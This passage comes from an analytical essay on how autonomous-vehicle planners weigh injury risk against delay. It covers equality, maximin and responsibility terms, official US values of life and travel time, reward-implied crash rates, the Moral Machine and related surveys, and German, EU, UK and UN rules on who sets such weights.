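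The equal weights in the 2022 test were above this threshold, but the survey weights are well below it. With the survey weights, path 1 gets a penalty of 0.021 and path 2 gets 0.025, so the planner chooses path 1 and leaves Ann alone. When Geisslinger ran the equality term by itself, the car's occupants suffered 5.42 more harm than under total risk alone, while everyone else together suffered only 0.08 less. That looks very much like the same effect, this time harming the passengers, although the figure for the occupants also includes crashes into fixed objects.

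Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be better in at least one way, because it would remove the inequality between them and the blind. Some egalitarians accept this but reply that other considerations outweigh the improvement. In the planner, this means keeping the equality weight below half the total-risk weight.

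A cap of this kind is the simplest fix, but it also limits how far the planner can reduce inequality when doing so would benefit someone. Alternatively, before scoring the paths, the planner can discard any path that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody. This comparison must include delay and comfort. Otherwise the planner would always rule out overtaking a cyclist, because waiting behind is safer for the cyclist and the lost time would not count.

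A better solution is to replace the equality term with the sum of the squared risks. Path 1 scores 0.0026 and path 2 scores 0.0041, so the planner takes path 1, which has the lower score. If a third path gave Ann and Ben a risk of 0.03 each, it would score 0.0018 and beat both. Squaring makes a reduction in risk count for more when the person's risk is high, which is close to what philosophers call prioritarianism. It still favours an even distribution of the same total, but raising anyone's risk always raises the score, so levelling down can never improve a path's score.

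### The worst harm, however unlikely

The usual objection to maximin is that it ignores probability. Under a rule based only on the largest possible harm, the car would accept a certain injury of 0.80 to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of an injury of 0.84. Adding the total-risk term reduces the problem, but the worst-harm term can easily dominate the sum because it is not multiplied by the probability of the harm.

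The exponent γ cannot correct this. With the invented injury curve used earlier, a cyclist's harm is 0.11 in a collision from behind and 0.84 in a head-on collision. Raising both harms to the power γ = 5.2 reduces the first to about 0.00001, which is comparable to an everyday risk, but the second only to 0.40, about 40,000 times as much, even if the chance of a head-on collision is negligible. An exponent large enough to sufficiently reduce the head-on value would bring the other practically to zero.

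In the simulation, using the worst-harm term alone did only slightly better than ignoring risk, with a total of 27.91 against 28.68. The term rewards paths on which a collision would be mild, even if that collision is very likely.

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner's use of ethical theory. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the debate concerned principles taken out of context and principles that can conflict. Conflict between principles is a weak objection to a weighted sum, because the sum is meant to settle such conflicts. The complaint about context is more serious for maximin. Rawls defended that rule for people who are choosing the basic institutions of a society and have no grounds for estimating how likely they are to end up in any particular position, whereas the planner is choosing a path for the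 next two seconds and has just estimated the probabilities.

A defender of the maximin rule could answer that the probability estimates are poor. As an earlier section showed, a small error in the predicted spread of a cyclist's position can change the probability of a collision fifteenfold, whereas speed and mass are easier to measure. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in probability, but not to treat a path that misses the cyclist by five metres like one that misses by 20 centimetres. Applying the maximin rule to each person's risk instead of their harm would take probability into account and still give priority to the worst-off.

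### A discount for the person at fault

The responsibility term has some intuitive support. Suppose a cyclist rides through a red light, and the car can either brake, leaving the cyclist with a risk of 0.04, or swerve, giving a pedestrian on the pavement a risk of 0.03. Without a discount, the car swerves. If the cyclist's r is 0.5, the cyclist's risk counts as 0.02 and the car brakes, which seems fairer to the pedestrian. Geisslinger and colleagues also hope that the discount will deter people who would otherwise step in front of cars, knowing the cars will stop.

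But a small error in the formula can reverse its effect. The preprint subtracts w_B × J_R without dividing by n, so a person's risk has a weight of w_B × (1/n − r). With two road users and an r of 0.6, that weight is negative, and putting the responsible person in more danger lowers the planner's penalty. Geisslinger and colleagues had said they wanted to rule this out. The dissertation's version uses a weight of w_B × (1 − r)/n, which is always positive.

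Even in the corrected version, the discount makes levelling down easier. If the responsible person has the lowest risk, raising that risk lowers the planner's total penalty once w_E exceeds half of w_B × (1 − r). With the survey weights, this happens when r is above about 0.55.

A larger problem is that the discount also applies when no other person is involved. In the running example with w = 2, the car waits behind the cyclist. If the cyclist has broken some rule and r is 0.5, the effective weight is 1, and the car passes at once. This raises the cyclist's expected harm from 1 unit to 10 and saves only ten seconds. Geisslinger describes the aim as taking responsibility into account when risk to one person must be traded against risk to another. To match that aim, the planner should apply the discount only when comparing risks to different people, and use the full risk when weighing safety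 against time.

The car may also assign fault to the wrong person. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a pedestrian who runs into the road could be careless or fleeing from an attacker. Geisslinger adds that a driver who seems to be at fault may be reacting to a vehicle the car's sensors cannot detect. The value of r for each offence is still undecided. The simulated traffic could not react, so no test has shown what the term does in practice.

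### Risk from the other person's position

All four terms use the car's own view of the danger. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that a manoeuvre can be predictable for the car and alarming for somebody else, as when a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. They also say the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt, but this seems mistaken, because the planner's harm formula gives the lighter and less protected party a higher score. The planner does not, however, estimate how uncertain other people are about what the car will do.

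In 683 simulated scenes, Tolksdorf and colleagues compared a car that minimised risk from its own perspective with one that averaged its own and other people's perspectives. Averaging raised the car's risk score by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered every other road user's by 8.4% to 22.3%. A car that considered only the others' perspectives did worst overall, because it accepted so much risk itself. The researchers had to set other people's uncertainty by hand, because models of how drivers predict what a self-driving car will do are still rudimentary.

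### Ethical valence

The Munich planner gives every road user the same standing unless they are responsible for the danger. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that some people have a stronger claim to protection than others. In its ethical valence theory, everyone on the road has a claim to safety, and the claim is stronger the more badly the person would be hurt. A valence is an extra weight on that claim, based on the person's category, such as pedestrian or passenger. A profile is the rule for deciding between competing claims.

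In ordinary driving, the valence multiplies the penalties for getting close to someone and for hitting them, so the car keeps further away from people with strong claims. If every available action would lead to a collision, the car stops considering its progress and compares expected harms. The harm to a person is their change of speed in the crash times a constant for how vulnerable they are, and the expected harm h averages this over the possible outcomes. Evans and colleagues describe three rules for choosing an action:

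- The utilitarian rule minimises the sum of valence × h over everyone involved.
- The contractarian rule minimises the largest expected harm, adjusted for valence, while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold. The car must also obey the traffic code and may not endanger people who had no part in the situation.
- The egalitarian rule minimises the sum of valence × variance × h, where the variance measures how unequal the harms are.

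For example, a car might have to choose between an expected harm of 0.3 to a cyclist and 0.5 to its passenger. Under the utilitarian rule, a car that gives both people equal valences puts the cyclist at risk. If the cyclist's valence is 2 and the passenger's is 1, the cyclist's harm counts as 0.6, and the car puts the passenger at risk instead. Under another profile, the "risk-averse altruist", the car favours the person with the highest valence unless the passenger would be severely hurt.

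The contractarian rule is also inspired by Rawls, but it improves on the Munich planner's worst-harm term because it uses expected harm, which takes probability into account. Its ban on endangering uninvolved people protects the pedestrian on the pavement without giving less weight to the cyclist's safety. The egalitarian rule has an even worse levelling-down problem. If the variance measures differences between people, as the rule's purpose suggests, it is zero whenever everyone faces the same expected harm. The score is then zero too, so the rule would choose certain death for everyone over a slight but unequal risk.

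Valences can also bring back distinctions that the Munich planner deliberately excludes. Evans and colleagues include age and gender among the possible categories, and one of their examples gives priority to the most vulnerable road user unless that would kill a child. They insist that a valence should reflect considerations such as vulnerability, fairness and liability, not a person's popularity. But the expected harm already includes vulnerability, so a valence based on vulnerability counts it twice. A valence based on age breaks the German and European guidelines that the Munich planner follows.

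## What does a weight say an injury is worth?

The weight w is an exchange rate between harm and whatever else the objective measures, so it determines how much delay a planner accepts to reduce risk. In the running example, the car switches from passing to waiting at w = 10/9, or about 1.11 seconds of delay per unit of harm. One unit is one serious injury per million encounters, so the same rate is 1.11 million seconds, or about 309 hours, per injury. If an hour of the passenger's time is worth $20, a car with this weight treats a serious injury to a cyclist as a loss of about $6,200.

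Few designers would defend that price if they heard it stated, but the number 10/9 doesn't look alarming. Governments have to state such prices openly because they use them to decide whether a safer junction is worth building.

### The official price of an injury

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, or $13.7 million in 2024 dollars. This is the total a large group would pay for small improvements in safety that prevent, on average, one death among them, not the price of any particular person's life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, the value is $10 million.

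The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* bases the estimate on studies of how much more employers have to pay for dangerous jobs. Analysts in the 1960s and 1970s used the victim's expected earnings, which leave out most of what people value in a life. The department averaged nine wage studies, with estimates from $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars, and adjusts the result for inflation and rising incomes. It rejected two others, at $21.7 million and $36.2 million, as implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average from $9.1 million to $12.7 million, so the official figure depends partly on which estimates economists found believable.

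Wage studies cannot supply a separate price for each kind of injury. The department therefore values an injury as a fraction of a death, based on how much quality of life the victim loses over their remaining years. It sets one fraction for each level of the MAIS scale, which grades a person's worst injury.

| Worst injury | Fraction of a death | Value in 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 0.003 | $41,000 |
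| 2 (moderate) | 0.047 | $644,000 |
| 3 (serious) | 0.105 | $1.44 million |
| 4 (severe) | 0.266 | $3.64 million |
| 5 (critical) | 0.593 | $8.12 million |
| 6 (unsurvivable) | 1 | $13.7 million |

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates commercial lorries and buses, still uses these fractions. But its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) adds medical bills, lost productivity and legal costs, so $1.44 million is probably low for a serious injury.

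The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for grant applicants, values travel time at $21.80 an hour in 2024 dollars. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists this as the federal rate per person for local personal travel. The method comes from the federal department's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016), which sets the rate at half the median household income, divided by the hours in a working year. The guidance acknowledges that the choice of one half is somewhat arbitrary, because neither the research nor expert opinion is uniform enough to settle it.

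The department also counts every minute equally because large savings are made up of small ones, although some research suggests that very small savings have negligible value. If ten seconds were worth nothing to a passenger, the car should wait behind the cyclist at any positive weight.

### What the car does at that price

Dividing $1.44 million by $21.80 gives about 66,000 hours of delay per serious injury, or seven and a half years. In the units of the running example, w is about 238.

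| Weight | Delay per serious injury | Price of a serious injury | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 139 hours | $3,000 | Pass at once |
| 10/9 | 309 hours | $6,700 | Passing at once and waiting tie |
| 2 | 556 hours | $12,100 | Wait |
| 238 | 66,000 hours | $1.44 million | Wait |

At the official price, waiting has by far the lowest total cost, at 248, against 1,434 for passing slowly and 2,380 for passing at once. Compared with passing at once, waiting costs the passenger 6 cents and spares the cyclist about $13 worth of expected harm. The car would wait until the delay reached about 20 minutes, then pass slowly.

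The car also waits at w = 2, where the implied value of an injury is less than a hundredth as high, so watching one encounter reveals very little about the car's weight. If the road takes a minute to widen, a car with a weight of 2 passes slowly, while a car with a weight of 238 still waits.

The weight of 238 is rough. The department tells analysts to test values of life from 56% to 140% of its main estimate, and its travel-time guidance allows a range of 35% to 60% of income. Together these ranges give weights from about 110 to 470. Counting 1.52 people per car, as the department's presentation does, lowers the weight from 238 to 156. If one in ten of the injured cyclists died, the weight would rise to 440.

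The harm figures are more doubtful, because they are invented and probably too high. They imply that if cars passed a cyclist 20 times a day without waiting, the cyclist would have a 7% chance of serious injury each year. But the car would still wait unless the figures were more than 200 times too high.

### Objections to pricing injury

Some people think that injury and delay have no common measure. Ten seconds' delay for each of 111,000 passengers adds up to about 309 hours, and a designer may be unable to say whether that is worse than one cyclist's shattered pelvis. If the two were exactly equally bad, one more hour would make the delay worse, but adding an hour doesn't seem to make the comparison any easier. They conclude that a single weight is more precise than anybody's values. The objection is fair, but a range of weights is often enough. Every weight from 110 to 470 makes the car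 wait, so the designer can settle this encounter without knowing the exact rate. In a closer case, the outcome would depend on which weight in the range the designer chose, and the objection would still hold.

Consent is a more serious difficulty. The official price comes from workers who accept a danger for higher wages, but the cyclist receives nothing and was never asked. Someone who would pay only $10 to remove a small risk from their own life may reasonably refuse $10 from a stranger who wants to impose the same risk on them. This seems to be a reason to set a higher price than the official one for imposed risks, not to leave them out of the calculation.

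The price also applies only to small risks. The department assumes that people will pay twice as much to avoid twice the risk, and it warns that the assumption fails once the payment would take a substantial share of their income. A weight based on its figures may suit ordinary overtaking, but it has no clear meaning in an emergency where the cyclist has an even chance of dying.

A weighted sum also does not reflect that the passenger gains the time while the cyclist bears the risk. The department limits one kind of unfairness by using the same value of life for everybody, whatever their age or income. But its guidance values business air travellers' time at two and a half times the rate for other business travellers, because air travellers have higher incomes. Suppose a taxi company did the same for a premium service whose passengers earn four times the median. An hour would be worth $87,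 w would fall to 59, and a cyclist's safety would count for a quarter as much because the passengers earn more. Using one national rate for time prevents this.

Defenders of putting a weight on harm usually reply that any moving car already trades harm against time. Even waiting behind the cyclist carries some risk, and the only way to impose none is to stay parked. They are right that the trade-off remains even if no one names a number. But a car's choices only put bounds on the weight, and no single weight may fit them all. A car that passes slowly under a limit of 6 units slows down at a rate of 1.5 seconds per unit of harm avoided, but does not wait, which would take only 0.8 seconds per unit.

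A better argument for trading delay against harm at a consistent rate is that inconsistent choices can delay passengers and also make cyclists as a group less safe. Suppose a car waits 20 seconds on one road to avoid 5 units of harm, but refuses to wait 10 seconds on another road to avoid 10 units. If it reversed both choices, it would save 10 seconds and prevent 5 more units of harm. The cyclists on the first road would still be worse off, so this doesn't resolve the worry about who bears the risk. It also gives no reason to prefer one consistent rate to another.

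### The crash rates that rewards would allow

The calculation also works backwards, from a published reward function to the amount of crashing at which driving stops being worthwhile. Knox and colleagues did this in 2021 by adding a completed trip to their comparison between parking and crashing halfway. They looked for the share of completed trips, p, at which driving and parking are equally good:

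**value of parking = p × value of a completed trip + (1 − p) × value of a crash halfway**

**distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip**

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of completed trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash.

A self-driving car might earn one point per metre, lose 100 points for a collision and get nothing for parking. If it crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip, it earns 5,000 − 100 = 4,900 points, so a trip that is certain to end in this crash scores higher than staying parked. The penalty cancels the car's earnings only if it crashes every 100 metres. To make parking the better choice for any car that crashes more than once in 500,000 kilometres, the designer would have to set the penalty at 500 million points.

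For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the crash rate of American 16- and 17-year-olds. To estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age, they multiplied it by 37, the factor by which alcohol raised the risk in another study. American law lets sober teenagers drive and forbids drunk driving, so they used the two rates as very rough bounds on the risk that society accepts. All nine reward functions would have allowed a crash rate far higher than either.

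Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Nobody seems to have intended the weights as prices for injuries. A weight chosen by trial and error may suit one learning algorithm and one simulator, but its effect elsewhere is unknown.

Newer reward functions do not look much stricter. In three discussed earlier, the penalty for a collision is 75%, 60% and 50% of the reward for reaching the goal. If parking scores zero, a crash ends the trip and the smaller terms are left out, parking scores higher than a guaranteed crash in all three, which is an improvement on most of the older functions. But driving still scores higher than parking for a car that crashes about once in every 1.25, 1.1 and 1.0 trip lengths, respectively. Three examples are too few to establish a trend,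 and the second system also had a separate penalty for harm.

These figures are not predictions of how often the cars will crash, since even a small penalty can be enough to make a car drive safely when safety rarely interferes with progress. The calculation matters more when safety and progress conflict, or when a car has learned to drive badly and the designer has to decide whether it should drive at all.

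### Why a bare weight is unreadable

A weight of 2 seconds per unit of harm becomes 2,000,000 if the designer counts harm in whole injuries instead of millionths of an injury, and 0.033 if the designer measures delay in minutes. The car drives identically in all three cases. A reader also cannot compare two weights in the same objective without knowing how large the terms usually are. For example, NovaDrive's weights of 0.1 on smoothness and 0.05 on collisions do not mean that a smooth ride matters twice as much as avoiding a crash.

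Terms can also overlap. Knox and colleagues give the example of an objective with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both count damage to the car, so neither weight alone is the full penalty for that damage.

The value of progress can be just as unclear. Many reward functions measure progress as the share of the route the car has covered, so a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes, as most people would. If points for progress don't reflect what passengers want, an injury penalty measured in those points doesn't mean much.

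To work out what a penalty amounts to, a reader also needs the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a trip. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one gave all of these along with the reward function, so they had to ask the teams behind the other nine for the missing details.

### What a developer could publish

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. They knew of nobody who had trained a self-driving car on such an objective. Some prices already exist. FMCSA puts the average cost of a crash involving a commercial vehicle at about $49,000 if nobody is hurt, $331,000 if somebody is injured and $15.2 million if somebody dies. A fatal crash therefore costs about 300 times as much as one without injuries. That spread is far wider than in one of the newer rewards,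 which subtracts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a cyclist. Other terms are harder to price. Passengers may be frightened when a car brakes late, even if it was never going to hit anything, and the penalties for breaking the law include lost time and prison as well as fines.

A developer could instead keep any units that suit the training and publish a conversion, such as "this car's penalty for one serious injury equals its penalty for 66,000 hours of delay". The developer would also need to state the assumed value of time and define a serious injury, but anyone could then compare the figure with the official price or with another company's cars.

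If the policy is a neural network, its behaviour may not match the weight used in training, so the developer should also report the prices implied by what the car does. A suitable measure is the department's "break-even" value of a statistical life, at which the benefits of an action equal its costs. Waiting ten seconds behind the cyclist costs 6 cents and avoids 9 units of harm, so it is worthwhile at any value of life above about $64,000. A developer could calculate this for thousands of encounters and publish the lowest break-even value among the safer options that the car did not take. If that value were $1 million, the car would have missed a safety benefit worth many times its cost at the official value of life.

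An outside investigator could do the same calculation from driving records, without seeing the weights. But halving the estimated harm would double every break-even value. A company would therefore have to publish its harm model along with the price, because underestimating the danger of a close pass would make the safer options look expensive.

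## Who should set the weights?

Publishing the weight a car gives to an injury would let outsiders criticise it, but somebody would still have to choose it. That choice matters more than any one driver's habits because, as the Bavarian research institute bidt points out, a human driver's decisions affect only the people nearby, while rules programmed in advance apply to every similar car. Whoever chooses needs to know how a given weight will affect the car's behaviour. They also need legitimacy, so that the people who bear the risk have a reason to accept the decision.

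### The manufacturer

If nobody intervenes, the manufacturer sets the weights. Its engineers have the harm model, the simulator and the crash records, so they are best placed to notice that lowering w from 1.2 to 1.1 makes the car pass every cyclist without waiting. They may not use this advantage, since the research teams that Knox and colleagues questioned had all set their weights by trial and error.

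The manufacturer has a weaker claim to set the weights. Its customer is the passenger, who saves time when the car passes a cyclist, while the cyclist has no contract with anyone. A taxi company whose cars wait behind cyclists will also be slower than a competitor whose cars don't. Lawsuits and bad publicity encourage caution, but they follow visible crashes, and the difference between six and ten serious injuries in a million passes is hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

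### What buyers want

Owners are an obvious alternative, since human drivers already decide how much room to give a cyclist. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, tested what owners might choose through six online surveys of US residents, with 182 to 451 participants in each.

In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved. Most people therefore wanted the car to minimise deaths, not to put others first regardless of numbers.

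Survey participants were less keen to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people than to have others use one. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a relative or another companion and rated how likely they were to buy each type of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to minimise casualties. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a program for other people's cars and 33 as something to buy.

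Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people would like others to buy self-sacrificing cars but would rather not buy one themselves. The usual solution is to make such cars compulsory, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that the regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying the adoption of safer cars. If automated cars prevented 1,000 deaths a year and self-sacrifice prevented one more, a nine-hour delay would cancel a year's benefit from the rule.

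The arithmetic is sound, but it is unclear whether people would refuse to buy the cars. The participants received 25 cents each to imagine a car that was not available, and Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that such early opinions may not last. Driverless taxis have also changed the situation, because passengers order a ride without choosing, or even seeing, how the car weighs harm.

### The ethical knob

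Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2017 that cars should have an "ethical knob". The passenger would turn it towards altruism (favouring people outside the car), towards egoism (favouring those inside), or to an impartial setting in the middle. They argue partly on legal grounds that the law often excuses a driver who harms somebody else to save their own life in an emergency, but it is much less clear that a manufacturer may make that choice for the driver years in advance.

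A knob is simply a weight that the owner controls. Suppose it sets a number a between 0 and 1, and the car minimises

**a × harm to the passenger + (1 − a) × harm to others**

If the car must choose between an expected harm of 0.5 to its passenger and 0.3 to a cyclist, it puts the cyclist at risk whenever a is above 0.375. At the impartial setting of 0.5, the car therefore endangers the cyclist, which an owner who chose "impartial" might not expect. Owners know their own values, but few could predict how the car would behave with a set to 0.35 or 0.4.

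Tesla has already sold something similar. Its rolling stop, described earlier, worked only if the driver had switched it on, so the owner could choose convenience over the letter of the law. The regulator objected to any setting that allowed rolling stops, regardless of who chose it.

The philosopher Patrick Lin called adjustable ethics settings a terrible idea in 2014, partly because an owner who selects a setting in advance becomes responsible for whom the car hits. Bonnefon and colleagues leave open whether a buyer who knowingly chose one version of an algorithm is to blame for the results. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that the knob would make everyone less safe. Their argument has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, as in these invented figures for a driver's yearly chance of being killed, in deaths per million:

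| Your setting | Everyone else impartial | Everyone else selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 4 | 7 |
| Selfish | 3 | 6 |

The selfish setting lowers your risk by 1 whatever other drivers choose. But if everyone chooses it, everyone has a risk of 6 when they could have had 4. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one setting on all cars, and that this is in each driver's interest.

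The prisoner's dilemma argument against leaving the knob to owners works between drivers, provided that most of them would choose selfishly. It doesn't cover people who only walk or cycle, because they have no knob and so cannot offer restraint in return for drivers' restraint. A selfish setting transfers risk to them. That seems a stronger reason against owner control than the prisoner's dilemma, since it would hold even if the setting made drivers as a group safer.

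### Forty million votes

The people at risk include almost everybody, so the public has the best claim to legitimacy. The largest attempt to consult it is the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. A car's brakes have failed, and the player chooses which of two groups it kills. A session has 13 such dilemmas. The groups differ in nine ways:

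- people or pets
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- male or female
- fit or unfit
- high or low social status
- crossing legally or illegally
- whether the car has to swerve to hit them

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They calculated how much each feature changed a group's chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

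These preferences varied in strength by region. Countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster, which included Japan and many other Asian countries, had a weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America, had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets. Players from individualistic countries cared more about the number of lives. If votes set the weights, a car might have to change them when it crosses a border.

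The players were volunteers, and young men were heavily over-represented, so the totals are not a representative measure of public opinion, even within one country. The design also forced players to choose between two groups. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that when people could also choose to treat both groups equally, most did so for features such as sex and status. A small average preference in the game may therefore come from people who would have chosen equal treatment if they could.

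The more serious problem for an ethical penalty term is that the game doesn't measure how players would trade risk against time. Its outcomes are certain, its victims' ages and jobs are known, and nobody loses any time. Someone who would always save five people over one might still want w to be 1, or 200. The votes also don't show how long a car should wait behind a cyclist, a decision it faces far more often than what to do when its brakes fail.

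The public could answer that question if somebody put it in terms of driving. In the running example, suppose D is the longest time, in seconds, that the car should wait before it passes slowly. At that point the two options have equal totals:

**D + w = 6 + 6w, so w = (D − 6) / 5**

A panel could set the weight by choosing the longest time the car should wait. A limit of 16 seconds gives a weight of 2, one minute gives 10.8, and about 20 minutes gives 238, which is the weight based on official values of injury and time. The panel would need to know how much danger the wait prevents, but its members would not have to understand an objective function.

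The UK government has tried a less mathematical approach. Its consultation on safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), describes six workshops in three places on how safely an automated car should drive. Participants described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and seldom used statistics. The public is better able to describe good driving than to decide whom a car should kill, though an engineer would still have to turn a word like "considerate" into a distance and a speed.

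### Two raters

A developer can also show people pairs of manoeuvres, ask which is better, and train a network to predict their answers. The network then supplies part of the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers widely use it for chatbots. Mbrice and colleagues used it for their Ethical Decision Head, the emergency component described earlier. Its reward gives a weight of 0.7 to a score learned from raters and 0.3 to safety rules.

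The learned score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers manoeuvre A to manoeuvre B depends on the difference between their scores. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A's score is one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the raters' answers.

The researchers wrote 200 crash scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers describing details such as the car's speed, its passengers and the pedestrians in each possible path. The researchers used a rulebook to identify the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians, which was swerving left in 100 scenarios, keeping course in 60 and swerving right in 40. Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied the relevant ethical theories, supplied the preferences.

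After two million training steps, the system chose the casualty-minimising action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). A system that always swerved left would have been right in half of the full set. When the researchers removed the raters and trained on a reward from the simulated environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3% during training. The same pipeline also learned to always keep course, which the researchers used as a check that the software worked.

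Mbrice and colleagues report that in about half of the scenarios the system chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties, and that the raters responded well. They conclude that the raters rewarded heroism. This is plausible, because in the virtual-reality driving study *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), about half of the participants were consistently willing to drive off a cliff to save one other character. However, those participants were in no real danger, and only 23% of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian.

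A technical failure would explain the result just as well. The trained system never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, although that was the most common correct answer. Neither a taste for self-sacrifice nor a reluctance to intervene explains why it would swerve right but never left. The researchers' training curves show the learned reward levelling off while the true result kept getting worse, which they attribute to the reward model fitting noise in the raters' answers. They report what the system did, but not how often the raters themselves preferred self-sacrifice.

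Even a perfectly trained system could have shown only what these two people preferred. If two people picked at random both prefer self-sacrifice, the share of the population that agrees with them could still be as low as 16% at the usual 95% confidence level, and these two were not picked at random. Mbrice and colleagues say that the finding is about this pair, so their broader claim that the method learns ethics "as humans live it" goes well beyond the evidence. The comparison with 90.3% also doesn't show that human feedback is a poor way to train the system, because the other reward was designed to lead to the answer the test counted as correct.

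Raters can supply judgements that are hard to put into a formula, and a larger and more varied panel would fix the sampling problem. But the developer would still pick the raters, write the scenarios and decide how much weight the answers get. Here the researchers capped the learned score at 3 points in either direction, so with a weight of 0.7 the raters could move the reward by at most 2.1 points, compared with 100 for the optional penalty for swerving into a pedestrian.

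### Rules against weighing people

Legislators have the clearest authority to decide how much risk one person may impose on another. Germany took up the question early. Traffic Technology Today reports that the transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of 14 scientists and experts, including engineers, philosophers, lawyers and theologians, led by former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Its *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report* (2017) set out 20 guidelines, and the cabinet adopted a plan to implement them.

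The code puts human life ahead of property. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, it forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. This rules out the Moral Machine players' preference for the young. *Guidance notes on automated driving published*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, adds that the code forbids offsetting victims by number but calls for programming that generally reduces the number of people harmed. The code itself says only that such programming may be justifiable.

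These two requirements are hard to separate in a planner. A term for total expected harm reduces injuries across millions of ordinary journeys, which is general programming in the code's sense. In an emergency, the same term steers the car towards one person to spare two. An engineer could switch the term off once a collision is certain, but the car would then need another way to choose.

Germany's autonomous driving act of 2021 began as the federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, a bill to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. The act requires the car to have a system that avoids and reduces damage. If the car can't avoid all damage and must choose what to harm, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers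 someone's life, the system may not weight lives by personal characteristics. The act omits the code's ban on offsetting numbers of victims.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černý and colleagues, 2020) sets out the non-binding recommendations of a European Commission expert group. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It recommended that this behaviour follow from how the car distributes risk in everyday driving, and that cars help correct the unequal danger that groups such as cyclists face. These recommendations are close to the Munich planner's approach, but the group gave no weights for the principles it wanted to combine.

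The European Union's 2022 type-approval regulation is binding. Like the German act, it forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. It also forbids putting the lives of people inside the car above the lives of those outside, which appears to outlaw the egoistic end of the ethical knob. The car's strategy for avoiding collisions should take the vulnerability of road users into account. The European Commission has since amended the regulation, partly to align it with the United Nations rules.

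These provisions all restrict the ratio between one person's weight and another's, but not the ratio between harm and delay. A car with w = 0.5 that passes every cyclist without waiting could therefore satisfy the provisions by treating all cyclists equally.

### Careful and competent

The newer rules compare the car with a human driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without these cars. The government's draft of June 2026 contains ten principles. One is that cars should minimise risk to occupants and other road users and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Another is that they should show particular consideration around people such as cyclists, children and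 disabled people. The consultation's closing date is 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

The United Nations has a similar standard for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Its general requirement, according to the UK government, is that the system should be no less safe than a careful, competent human driver. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the text of the regulation in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice issued on 30 July gives the member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

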